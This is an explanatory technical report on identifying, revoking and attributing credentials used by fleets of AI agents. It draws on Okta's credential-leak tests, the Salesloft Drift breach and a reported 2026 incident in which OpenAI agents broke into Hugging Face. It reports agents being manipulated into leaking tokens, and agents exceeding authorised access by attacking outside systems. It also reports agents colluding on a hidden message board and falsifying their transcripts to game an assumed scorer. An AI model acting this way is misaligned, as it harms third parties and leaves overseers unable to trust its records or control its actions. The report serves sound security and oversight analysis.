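In one test, Okta built a website for an invented pie business and told an agent to fill in its inquiry form. Although nobody asked for credentials, the agent entered all the ones it had access to in the email address field: email addresses, passwords, API keys and GitHub access tokens. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model made to work without the usual safety restrictions, so the result may be weak evidence about the models that companies normally deploy.

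Okta also tested two Anthropic models, which are closer to what a company would use. The researchers asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as an IT helpdesk administrator. The user had given the agent standing permission to read certain items in the computer's password store, and it sent a Wi-Fi password to the attacker over Telegram.

The test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 took more steps, and no single request looked like a request to hand over a secret. The premise was that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account and could therefore give the agent orders. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but not to show it in Telegram, saying that would be unsafe. The agent agreed and displayed the refresh token in a window on the computer instead. The attacker then reset the agent, which erased its memory of displaying the token, and asked for a screenshot of the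 desktop. The agent posted a screenshot to the chat with the token in it.

In another test, an agent gave up the refresh token for a test Gmail account when asked, and only then correctly warned that posting it in Telegram was a risk and that the user should revoke it.

These tests show that agents can give credentials away, but they don't measure how often this happens. Kirk and Daly don't report the number of attempts or the success rate, and Kirk says in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that the team had "just started playing around with OpenClaw". Okta, which ran the tests, also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells a remedy. Some agents refused, and those using Claude models often recognised a suspicious request, especially after repeated attempts. In the Telegram tests, the attacker had the user's own authority over the agent, which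 an attacker posing as a customer to a refund agent wouldn't have.

The tests are still directly relevant to the decision to stop one process. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents' keys in hardware, describes the usual credential as a secret that anyone can export, protected by controls that someone can persuade the agent to ignore. A refund agent that reads its key from a settings file fits this description. If a customer's message could persuade it to pay out money, another might well persuade it to include the key in a reply, and stopping the process wouldn't undo the leak.

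### Running two keys side by side

To avoid an outage, ATXP recommends that the operator cancel the old key only after the agents have moved to the new one, as in a routine rotation.

A gradual key change works well against an outside thief. Suppose someone copied the refund key from an old backup and none of the 40 agents is at fault. The company moves all the agents to a new key over half an hour, then cancels the old one. With the same invented figures, the thief's extra half-hour costs $1,000, while immediate revocation would have cost $6,000 in idle agents. The company doesn't need to find a compromised agent, but it must keep the new key out of the backups that exposed the old one.

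Against a compromised agent, overlapping keys work only if that agent doesn't get the new one. The company would have to give the new key to 39 agents and leave the suspected agent with the old one. That is difficult if all 40 read the key from the same file, and it again depends on suspecting the right agent. If the company picks the wrong one, cancelling the old key stops an uncompromised agent, while the compromised agent continues with the new key.

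### Splitting the fleet

When the company has no suspect, it can use new keys to find one. It gives one key to 20 of the agents and another to the other 20, then waits. If the next false refund comes in on the first key, the culprit is among the first 20, or someone has a copy of their key. The company then splits that group.

In the worst case, the suspect group shrinks from 40 to 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1, which takes six rounds. Using more keys per round shortens the search. With four keys the company needs at most three rounds, and with seven it needs at most two. To guarantee finding the agent in one round, it needs 40 keys, which means giving every agent its own.

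The old key is useful during the search too. Once all 40 agents have switched, any request on the old key very probably comes from outside. The company can leave that key active for a while and watch for such requests, with its refund limit set close to zero if the service allows separate limits for each key.

Each round costs money because the company has to let the misuse continue. But it doesn't have to finish the search. It can stop after any round and revoke only the key of the group that contains the culprit. Suppose that one agent is compromised, that it sends a false refund every hour, and that handing out keys interrupts nobody. With the same losses as before, the totals are:

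| Rounds before revoking | Misuse during the search | Outage for the remaining group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $1,500 | $5,500 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $750 | $6,750 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $150 | $12,150 |

On these figures, the company should split the fleet once and then cut off 20 agents. Finding the compromised agent by splitting costs twice as much as stopping every agent at the start.

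The search also depends on the misuse continuing. An attacker who notices the new keys may wait until the company stops looking, and an agent misled by a single message may never repeat the mistake, so a quiet week doesn't prove the alarm was false. If the cause is a message in a queue, and the company moves that queue to another agent between rounds, the misuse moves too and the search points to the wrong group. If two agents in different groups are compromised, false refunds appear on both keys and the first split doesn't narrow the search.

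### The Salesloft Drift breach

The theft of Drift's tokens in August 2025 forced this kind of decision on several companies at once. Drift chats with visitors to a company's website and passes their details to the sales staff. This requires access to the company's other software, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Each company that used Drift granted this access separately, so Drift held a different OAuth token for each one.

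Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reconstructed the theft. According to Salesloft, the thief had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and copied code from it. The thief then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud service and took the customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, starting on 8 August or earlier and continuing until at least 18 August. The thief then searched that data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake.

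Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though later articles often drop "potentially". Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers only to a "small number" of customers whose data the thief may have reached. Google and Salesforce may be counting different things, since a thief can hold a company's token without using it.

Salesloft, Salesforce and Google each cut off access, in stages:

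| Date in 2025 | Action | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | Every customer that had connected Drift to Salesforce, until it reconnected |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disabled the Drift connection | The same customers, including any that had reconnected |
| 28 August, later that day | Salesforce disabled every other Salesloft integration | Customers that connected Salesloft's main sales platform to Salesforce, for about ten days |
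| By 28 August | Google revoked the affected users' tokens for Drift Email and disabled Drift's integration with Google Workspace | Every customer that used Drift with Google Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft took Drift offline | All Drift customers, for 11 days |

The first revocation stopped the stolen Salesforce tokens, but the stolen Drift Email tokens apparently remained valid for about another week. Salesloft initially believed that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. Sophos' *Advisory* (2025) dates Salesloft's first warning to 20 August and its admission that all Drift integrations could be affected to 27 August. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the thief had also taken Drift Email tokens and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts.

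Salesforce took the most drastic step when it disconnected products other than Drift. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) reported the same day that the company had found no evidence of malicious activity in those integrations, and Mandiant later found only limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application. Yet for ten days that application couldn't record users' activity in Salesforce or import records from it, and the forecasting tools were unavailable. Users could still make calls and send emails, and Salesloft's other AI agents kept working with the last data they had received. After Salesforce restored the connection on 7 September, Salesloft's staff had to reconcile each customer's records before data transfers could resume.

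Salesforce couldn't yet know that the main platform was clean. Because the potential damage (*L* in the cost model) was very large and Mandiant's check would take days, even a small probability of compromise could justify the outage. Most of the outage also fell on Salesloft and its customers rather than on Salesforce, and a company has a lower threshold for causing an outage that mostly affects others.

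The breach also shows how a replacement credential can end up with the wrong party. On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which gave Drift new tokens. About a week later it advised customers who used API keys to create new ones and enter them in Drift. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, so customers who followed this advice promptly were giving new credentials to a company whose systems the investigators hadn't yet cleared. Salesloft did not mention any theft of the new tokens in its notices. From 5 September it stopped advising customers to reconnect and advised them only to revoke their keys.

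### Separate tokens in one place

Drift's customers had separate credentials, which helped them in some respects. Each token opened only one customer's data, so the outcome could vary by customer and even by service. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that a token for Drift Email had exposed one mailbox. Google could revoke the affected users' email tokens individually. Any customer could also have disconnected Drift without affecting the others.

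But one company stored all the tokens together, and the thief got into that store. Salesloft and Salesforce therefore had to treat every token as stolen, and revoked them all. To customers, this looked much like the loss of a shared key, but the cause was different. When 40 agents share one key, a leak from any of them exposes the access of all 40. A leak of one customer's Drift token would have exposed only that customer. The other customers were at risk because their tokens were kept in the same place.

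In *When Authorization Outlives Intent*, Kolhe (2026), who leads product strategy for Okta's AI agent business, blames tokens that stayed valid for months after Drift received them. Shorter lifetimes would probably have helped little, since The Hacker News reports that the thief also had refresh tokens.

In *When Your Agent Crosses Multiple Independent Systems, Who Vouches for It?* (2026), Kolhe blames the lack of coordination between companies and points out that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, heard of the breach only on 23 August. The thief's access to Salesforce had ended three days earlier, but the delay still mattered because the exported data contained 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable those, and Cloudflare couldn't replace them until it knew that someone had taken them.

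A similar breach followed in June 2026 at Klue, which sells software for tracking a company's competitors. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, describes how a thief used one compromised service-account credential to enter Klue's systems and steal the OAuth tokens that connected its customers to Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services. Salesforce reported possible access to some customers' data in its *Security Advisory* (2026), and disabled the Klue app for all customers.

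The same can happen inside a single company. If the refund company replaced its shared key with 40 separate ones but kept them all in the settings file that every agent reads, one compromised agent could still expose all 40. The company would then have to revoke every key, causing the same outage as before.

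## Attribution: finding out which agent acted

Splitting the fleet exposes a compromised agent only if the misuse continues. The refund company would rather identify the agent from refunds it has already issued, which requires logs. Attribution means establishing which instance performed an action, from which configuration, and for which principal. Each of these needs its own evidence, and a log can contain evidence for one but not the other two.

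### Instance, configuration and principal

Suppose each agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment for running a program, and the payments service records which container sent each refund request. The container's name then identifies the instance. But companies usually delete containers when a task ends. If this company kept no record of what it started in each container, it can't find out later which instructions an agent was following or whose request it was handling.

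If every copy signs in as "refund-agent, version 12", the log records which configuration acted but not which copy. That is enough when the instructions are at fault, because all 40 copies have the same fault and the company can withdraw version 12. But if only one copy has read a hostile message, the log won't show which one it was.

Other logs identify only the principal, as when a sales manager has built several agents on one OAuth grant.

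To stop the misuse without stopping everything else, the company has to know which instance acted. To prevent a repeat, it usually has to know the configuration as well. In a dispute over who should repay the money, the principal matters most.

All three answers together still don't establish who was at fault. If a customer's hidden instructions misled agent 17 into making the refund, the answers would be agent 17, version 12 and the company's authority, even though the customer caused it. To find that out, the company also needs the messages the agent had read.

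### Failures in identifying the principal

In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of principal attribution failure: shared credentials, agents that serve several users, and missing links between an agent and its owner.

When agents share an API key, it is obvious that the log doesn't identify which one acted. The log is more misleading when an agent uses a person's login, because it then contains a plausible name. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that no later log can distinguish an agent using a person's credential from that person. They work for Aurite AI, which is testing an agent control system with its first customers, and their paper explains the design without measuring how well it works.

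An agent that serves several users can use a valid credential for the wrong person. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies this in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with fictional users. The researchers stored the logins of 99 users in one shared memory, as notes that each list an owner, an app and a credential. When a user gives the agent a task, a search adds the most relevant notes to the agent's prompt. These may include another user's login, even though the experiment involves no attacker.

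The study measures three rates and multiplies them to get the rate of harm: how often agents are exposed to such a login, how often they use it once exposed, and how often that use changes an account. In an invented example, if the wrong login reached the prompt in half of all tasks, the agent used it in a fifth of those, and half of those uses changed something, 5% of tasks would alter a stranger's account.

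The app would log each of these actions under the login's owner, who hadn't asked for any of them. Only the agent's operator could correct the entries, and only if it had recorded whom the agent was serving at the time. According to *Whose Credential Is It?*, the agent usually has the owner's identity when it saves a login, so omitting the owner from memory is a design choice.

The link between agent and owner is missing when a company can see that an agent is active but can't find anyone responsible for it. Oswal and Cadeddu propose searching for such agents by comparing the code that creates agents, the deployments that run them and the credentials that issuers have given out. They worry much more about a running program whose credential appears nowhere in the code than about an agent that exists in code but never runs. A company with an incomplete list of agents may also fail to consider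 the one that acted.

### Narrowing the candidate set

The candidate set is the set of instances that could have performed a logged action, given the evidence so far. With a shared key, it starts with all 40 refund agents. One bit of information is enough to halve the set, so if each agent is equally likely, the company needs log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits to identify the one that acted.

The count assumes that one of the 40 instances sent the request. The company has to consider separately whether an outsider sent it using a copy of the key.

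Suppose that the payments service also logs the address each request came from:

`14:03:22  key=pay_live_7Q  addr=203.0.113.24  POST /refunds  amount=480.00  result=ok`

The company runs ten agents on each of four machines, and each machine has its own internet address. The address in the log belongs to one of these machines, so ten candidates remain. This also makes an outside thief unlikely, unless the thief has broken into that machine.

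The company also has an orchestrator, a program that starts the agents, assigns their tasks and logs the time of every call they make to an outside service. Two of the ten agents on the machine called the payments service at about 14:03:22.

| Evidence | Candidates left | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key | 40 | 5.3 |
| Source address | 10 | 3.3 |
| Times in the orchestrator's log | 2 | 1.0 |

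Even this incomplete answer is worth having. At the earlier figures, stopping two agents costs $100 an hour instead of $2,000.

One of the two remaining agents may be more likely to have acted than the other. The false refunds went to a bank account that matched no order, so the company can search the messages each agent has read for that account number. If it appears in only one agent's queue, that agent is a strong suspect. But an attacker can disguise the number, for example by spelling out the digits, so a search that finds nothing doesn't clear either agent.

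### When the clues are weak

The source address rules out none of the 40 agents if all their traffic leaves through one gateway.

The company can recover the lost information if the service also logs the source port, a number that distinguishes connections from the same address, and the gateway records which machine was using each port at the time. For this reason, the Internet Engineering Task Force has recommended since 2011 that services on the public internet log source ports with accurate times.

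Clocks cause a less obvious problem. If the company's clock and the service's clock may differ by up to 15 seconds, any call within 15 seconds on either side could be the one in the log. Suppose each agent calls the payments service once every five minutes on average, at random times. The expected number of candidates is then

*1 + (n − 1)(1 − e^(−rw))*

where *n* is the number of agents that share the address, *r* is each agent's rate of calls and *w* is the length of the window. The 1 is the agent that really made the call. The rest are agents that happened to make another call in the same window.

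| Clocks may differ by up to | Candidates if the address identifies the machine | Candidates if all 40 share an address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 15 seconds | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 1 minute | 4.0 | 13.9 |
| 5 minutes | 8.8 | 34.7 |

The address adds almost nothing when the clocks agree to within a second, but if they are five minutes apart, the orchestrator's log is nearly useless, even though its entries are correct. Real traffic is also less regular than the formula assumes, because agents tend to be busy at the same time of day. An orchestrator may also log the start of a call while the service logs its end, which widens the window further.

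Software often includes its own name in a request, and an operator could tell each agent to add a label such as "refund-agent-17". Labels help trace honest mistakes, because an agent that misreads an invoice has no reason to give a false name. But an attacker who controls agent 17 can label its requests "refund-agent-23", and the company would then suspect only the wrong agent. Oswal and Cadeddu warn against taking the caller's identity from a label in the request, since the agent can then choose who it is. They want the service to use the identity that the connection has proved.

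The orchestrator's log has a similar weakness if the agents can write to it. Agent 17 could delete its entry for 14:03:22, leaving only the honest agent that happened to call at the same moment. A company is safer if a separate process records the calls and the agents have no permission to change the file. (Tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, belong with the evidence needed to convince an outsider.)

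### Which fields would have settled it

A few extra fields would have identified the refund agent without guesswork, but no single system can supply them all.

| Field | Who must record it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of a credential that only one instance holds | The payments service, after checking the credential | The instance |
| Configuration version, with each instance's start and stop times | The orchestrator | The configuration |
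| The person or case the agent is working for | The issuer, inside the token, or the orchestrator, in its task records | The principal |
| A request number that appears in both companies' logs | The orchestrator creates it and the payments service stores it | Which two entries describe the same request |
| Source address and port | The payments service, with the gateway's own records | The machine |

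Only the credential identifier can identify a single agent by itself, and this requires a separate identity for each instance. The request number is nearly as good if the orchestrator creates a new random one for every call and attaches it after the request has left the agent. The company can then look up the number to find the agent. Letting the agent attach the number is less reliable because a compromised agent can reuse one that belongs to another agent.

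The company can't make the payments service log anything new, but it can put its own gateway in front of the service. The agents send their refund requests to this gateway, which checks which agent is calling, logs the call, adds the shared key and forwards the request. The service still receives one key for all 40 agents, but the company has a record of each agent's calls. This works only if none of the agents has a copy of the key, because an agent with a copy can bypass the gateway.

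Investigators must also be able to match the records afterwards. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, an agent's name takes a different form in the database, the audit log and the access policies. They keep a fixed mapping between the three forms so that investigators can follow one agent through all three places.

### Rules that require unique identification

Organisations had this problem with people long before they used AI agents, and several established rules require each user to have a separate identity. How far these rules apply to software depends on their wording.

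The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires organisations to "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity". It defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". This technical safeguard for electronic health records is mandatory, though the rule lets organisations adapt or replace some others when they have good reason.

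The word "entity" is ambiguous. A hospital could argue that it means organisations and that a program is only a tool of whoever runs it. A regulator could reply that an agent with its own login has authorised access in practice, and that the rule fails in its purpose of tracking who used a record if 40 agents share that login. Even if the regulator is right, the rule doesn't specify whether the "entity" is the configuration or each running copy.

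The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which merchants and payment companies follow when they handle card data, requires a unique ID for every user and permits shared accounts only as an exception. The organisation must document why it needs the shared account, have management approve it, limit how long people use it, confirm each person's identity before granting access, and be able to attribute every action to an individual user. The unique-ID requirement does not apply to accounts on shop tills that can access only one card number at a time.

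PCI DSS has separate rules for application and system accounts. They limit the accounts' permissions and restrict people from signing in with them, but don't require a separate account for each running copy of a program. A company whose 40 agents share one application account may therefore comply. The company would have more trouble justifying an agent that uses an employee's login, because the log would record the agent's actions as the employee's.

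The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST Special Publication 800-53, comes closest to covering agents. Its control on identifying users requires an organisation to identify each user uniquely and to "associate that unique identification with processes acting on behalf of those users". An agent working for an employee is such a process. But the control requires a link only to the employee, so it can show whom the agent acted for but not which instance acted. NIST also allows some authorised use of group credentials without individual sign-in, although a stricter control for high-impact systems requires people to authenticate individually before they use a shared account.

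Another control in the catalogue does require organisations to uniquely identify services and applications, but each organisation decides which ones. None of NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems includes this control.

The catalogue's account-management control requires an organisation to change a shared account's password or key when someone leaves the group that uses it. The requirement refers to individuals. If a company applied it to agents that run for five minutes each, it would be constantly replacing the key.

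None of these rules clearly requires a company to distinguish one copy of an agent from another, so a company can meet the rules for people and still be unable to tell which of its 40 refund agents sent a request.

### Whose agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had to find out whose agents they were. They turned out to be OpenAI's, and OpenAI then had to find out which of its agents had taken part.

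| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents gain access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
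| 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had recognised the breach as the work of an autonomous agent system and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but didn't know which model was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says the company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

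The two companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that it had no sign of a link to Hugging Face when the alert arrived on 19 July. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

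Like the refund company's addresses and times, this was secondary evidence, and each company had only part of it. Hugging Face could see what the agents had done in its systems but apparently hadn't traced the server name to OpenAI when it made its disclosure. OpenAI could see its own agents but didn't know that the stolen credentials mattered until Hugging Face recognised them. The companies put the evidence together nine days after the intrusion began.

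Reid and colleagues sort agent systems by how much common governance the agents have, and this case falls at the weak end of their scale. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can require them all to carry identifiers, but no central authority can require this on the open internet. Hugging Face had no way to make an unknown operator's agents identify themselves.

OpenAI's own staff had traced suspicious activity much earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning within the research environment, and responders linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. Better attribution wouldn't have changed the decision in June, because the responders already knew which evaluation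 was involved.

Shared credentials played a smaller part in the intrusion than one might expect. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had, by design, used the same credential for an internal store of software packages, but OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, several days before the intrusion. The agents did share Hugging Face credentials that they had found exposed on the internet. One agent posted 14 of these where other agents could read them. A log of requests made with these credentials would presumably identify the Hugging Face users they belonged to, not the agents that made the requests.

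### Telling 1,200 agents apart

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided API credits, of which the investigators used about $400,000. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report.

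About 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The board had no sign-in, so the agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. At first the investigators didn't know whether each name belonged to a single agent. They thought PHASEONE, one of the most common names, was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

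On 13 July one agent admitted on the board that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action by mistake. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages in total. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but an agent could publish a key under any name.

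The investigators had firmer evidence in OpenAI's transcripts, which recorded the actions and written reasoning of the agent in each run. Each run is one instance, so they could identify the instance that sent a message by finding the transcript in which the agent wrote it, whatever name the agent had used. The transcripts also identified the model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

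To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search for the origin of each. It found the exact action behind 93. For another six, it found which agent was responsible but not the action, mostly because a transcript ended early or was missing a stretch of activity. It couldn't trace the last one.

The investigators conclude from this that their transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample supports a share of 95% but not much more. If the true share were exactly 95%, about one sample in 27 would give a result this good.

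An earlier attempt, on the investigators' second visit, had gone much worse. They had only about 285 transcripts. Of the 100 messages they sampled, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI later found the source of six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. The messages on the board were equally available both times, but most of the records needed to identify who wrote them were missing at first.

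Two of the 100 messages came from an agent that had lost part of its memory when its container reset. It later found its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. If asked, it would have honestly but wrongly denied sending them.

### How the investigators counted 700

The figure of about 1,200 participants is close to the number of transcripts that matched a simple text search. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location and found it in 1,196, of which 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier selection added about 100 more, so the investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts to read.

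The figure of about 700 attackers depends more on judgement. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them all and mark any agent that attacked Hugging Face or clearly acted in support of the attack. Searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials counted. The 700 therefore includes agents that contributed to quite different degrees, some perhaps only briefly.

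The model also made mistakes. In a separate search for falsified records, it missed a case involving the agent that had founded the message board. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which nobody noticed at first. Wijk and colleagues add that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. They found no instance of it misleading them but can't rule it out. They present 700 as a rough number.

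The timing of actions was also uncertain, because the transcripts recorded roughly when each run began and ended but not when the agent took each action. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to be close together, so the method is probably less accurate where they are far apart than it was in the test.

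These estimated times are accurate enough to chart how the attack developed but not to identify who wrote each message. About 63,000 messages in five days is an average of almost nine a minute, so an estimate accurate to one minute either way would leave about 17 messages to choose from, and more at the busiest hours. The investigators could trace individual messages because they had the text of each one and could search the transcripts for it. The refund company could do the same with amounts and bank account numbers if its orchestrator logged them.

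### Records the agents had altered

Some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%), the investigators found that an agent had run something other than the command on record. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. The investigators can't rule out subtler ones, since a successful falsification would be hard to see.

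OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two reports may cover different logs, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they finished theirs. Their account is stronger on whether agents altered any transcripts at all, because it describes a specific test in which the recorded output was visibly false.

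The falsified entries have little effect on the count of participants. They changed what a transcript showed an agent doing, but not which run the transcript belonged to. An investigator could therefore identify the right instance but be wrong about what it did. An agent that hid its part in the attack this way would be missing from the 700, though the investigators saw no sign of any agent doing so on that scale.

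Agents could probably have edited or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, because they had by then gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier in the month. They consider it unlikely that anyone changed the record in a way that matters, but they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July to check this.

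## Nonrepudiation: evidence that survives a denial

OpenAI accepted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the outside investigators only had to work out what the agents had done. Other operators may have good reasons to deny involvement. Suppose the payments service holds the refund company responsible for the false $480 refund, and the company denies that any of its agents requested it. The service can produce its log entry for 14:03:22, but it wrote that entry itself, so a court might want better evidence.

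Nonrepudiation means having evidence that lets a third party reject someone's false denial that they performed an action. It is harder to achieve than authentication or attribution because the evidence has to convince someone more sceptical. For authentication, the evidence only has to convince the service when the request arrives. For attribution, it has to convince an investigator, who usually trusts the company's own records and can act on a probable answer. For nonrepudiation, it may have to convince a court that sees it a year later, has no reason to trust either side, and must consider whether one of them fabricated it.

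### Who might deny what

| Who makes the denial, and to whom | The denial | Who might have faked the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One team in the company, to another | "That was one of your agents." | Whoever runs the company's logs |
| The company, to a customer | "Our agent never promised you a refund." | The customer |
| The company, to a court | "None of our agents requested this refund." | The payments service |
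| The payments service, to the company | "You never asked us to revoke the key." | The company |

Sharing a key among 40 agents causes trouble mainly in the dispute between teams, because that is the only dispute where anyone needs to know which agent acted. The customer and the payments service just need to show that the message or request came from the company. A customer may have only a screenshot of the chat, which anyone can edit. If the agent signed its messages, the customer could keep a signed copy.

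The last row concerns receipt of a message, which NIST also includes under nonrepudiation. If the company asks the service to revoke its key and the false refunds continue, the company needs proof that the service received the request. A success code in the company's own log is weak proof, since the company could have written that line itself. A receipt signed by the service would be much stronger.

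### Why a shared secret can't settle a dispute

Some services use a secret more carefully than an ordinary API key. The agent never sends the secret and instead attaches a code calculated from the secret and the request. This keyed code, or message authentication code (MAC), works as follows:

1. The payments service and the company's agents all have a secret *K*.
2. An agent writes a request *m*, such as a refund of $480 to a particular account. It calculates *t = MAC(K, m)* and sends both *m* and *t*.
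3. The service calculates *MAC(K, m)* itself and accepts the request if the result equals *t*.

If someone alters the amount on the way, the codes no longer match. The service can also rule itself out as the source of the code, so the code must have come from an agent or someone with a stolen copy of *K*.

A judge can't rule out the service so easily. The service checked the code by repeating the calculation the agent used to create it, so it could also have written a request for $4,800 and calculated a valid code itself. An expert witness couldn't tell which of them wrote the request, because the code would match in either case.

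A plain API key is even weaker evidence. The agent sends the key itself with every request, and the key doesn't depend on the amount, so the service could attach it to any request.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature removes doubt about whether the service forged the request. The service has only the agent's public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so it can show a judge a request that it couldn't have signed itself.

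But if the company copies the private key to all 40 agents, a signature proves only that someone with the key signed.

| Evidence of the refund request | Who could have produced it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry with an API key | The payments service or any of the 40 agents | Nobody, without trusting the log |
| Keyed code | The payments service or any of the 40 agents | Anyone who has the secret |
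| Signature, with the private key copied to 40 agents | Any of the 40 agents | Anyone |
| Signature, with the private key in one agent | That agent | Anyone |

An outside thief who has copied the key or secret is an additional suspect in every row.

The signature must also cover the whole request, which common protocols don't ensure. With DPoP, the proof-of-possession protocol, an agent signs the web address it is calling, the type of request and the time, but not the body. The company could admit that its agent contacted the refund address at 14:03:22 and still deny the amount and the bank account. With client certificates, the agent signs only while setting up the connection. Both ends then protect the data with shared secrets, so either could have forged the requests that followed.

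To have evidence of the refund itself, the service needs a signature over the full request and has to keep both the request and the signature. A service that only authenticates the agent has no reason to store the signature after checking it.

### Control of the key

A key issued to one agent is good evidence only if nobody else could use it. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can copy a model's weights and run them in many instances at once. They conclude that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without binding the instance to hardware.

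A security chip can generate a private key and sign with it without ever releasing it, which prevents a thief from using the key on another machine. But a program on the same machine doesn't need a copy of the key if it can send signing requests to the chip. If ten agents run on that machine, the chip or its supporting software must check which agent sent each request. An administrator who controls that check may be able to sign as any of them.

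If the company disputes a signature, the dispute is therefore about who could use the key at the time. A purchase record for a secure chip isn't enough to establish that. The service would need evidence of how the company had configured the chip and which programs had access, and the company holds most of that evidence.

### A record that the agent can't change

Evidence also has to remain intact until someone needs it. NIST's security catalogue includes several ways to protect logs. An organisation can store them on a physically separate system, so that an attacker who takes over the agent's machine doesn't also control the log. It can also record them on write-once media, where entries can't be overwritten, or require two people to approve a deletion.

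These measures work well against a compromised agent but less well against a dishonest operator, who controls both systems. A hash chain lets an outsider detect changes made by either the agent or the operator. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The logging program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint.

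Real hash functions are too complicated to compute by hand, but a toy rule shows the principle. The rule multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the agent's number and the refund amount, and keeps the last three digits.

| Log entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 5 refunds $120 | 0 × 7 + 5 + 120 = 125 | 125 |
| Agent 17 refunds $480 | 125 × 7 + 17 + 480 = 1,372 | 372 |
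| Agent 31 refunds $75 | 372 × 7 + 31 + 75 = 2,710 | 710 |

Suppose someone later changes "Agent 17" to "Agent 23" in the second entry. That entry's fingerprint becomes 378, and the third entry's becomes 752. Anyone who wrote down 710 beforehand can see that the log has changed.

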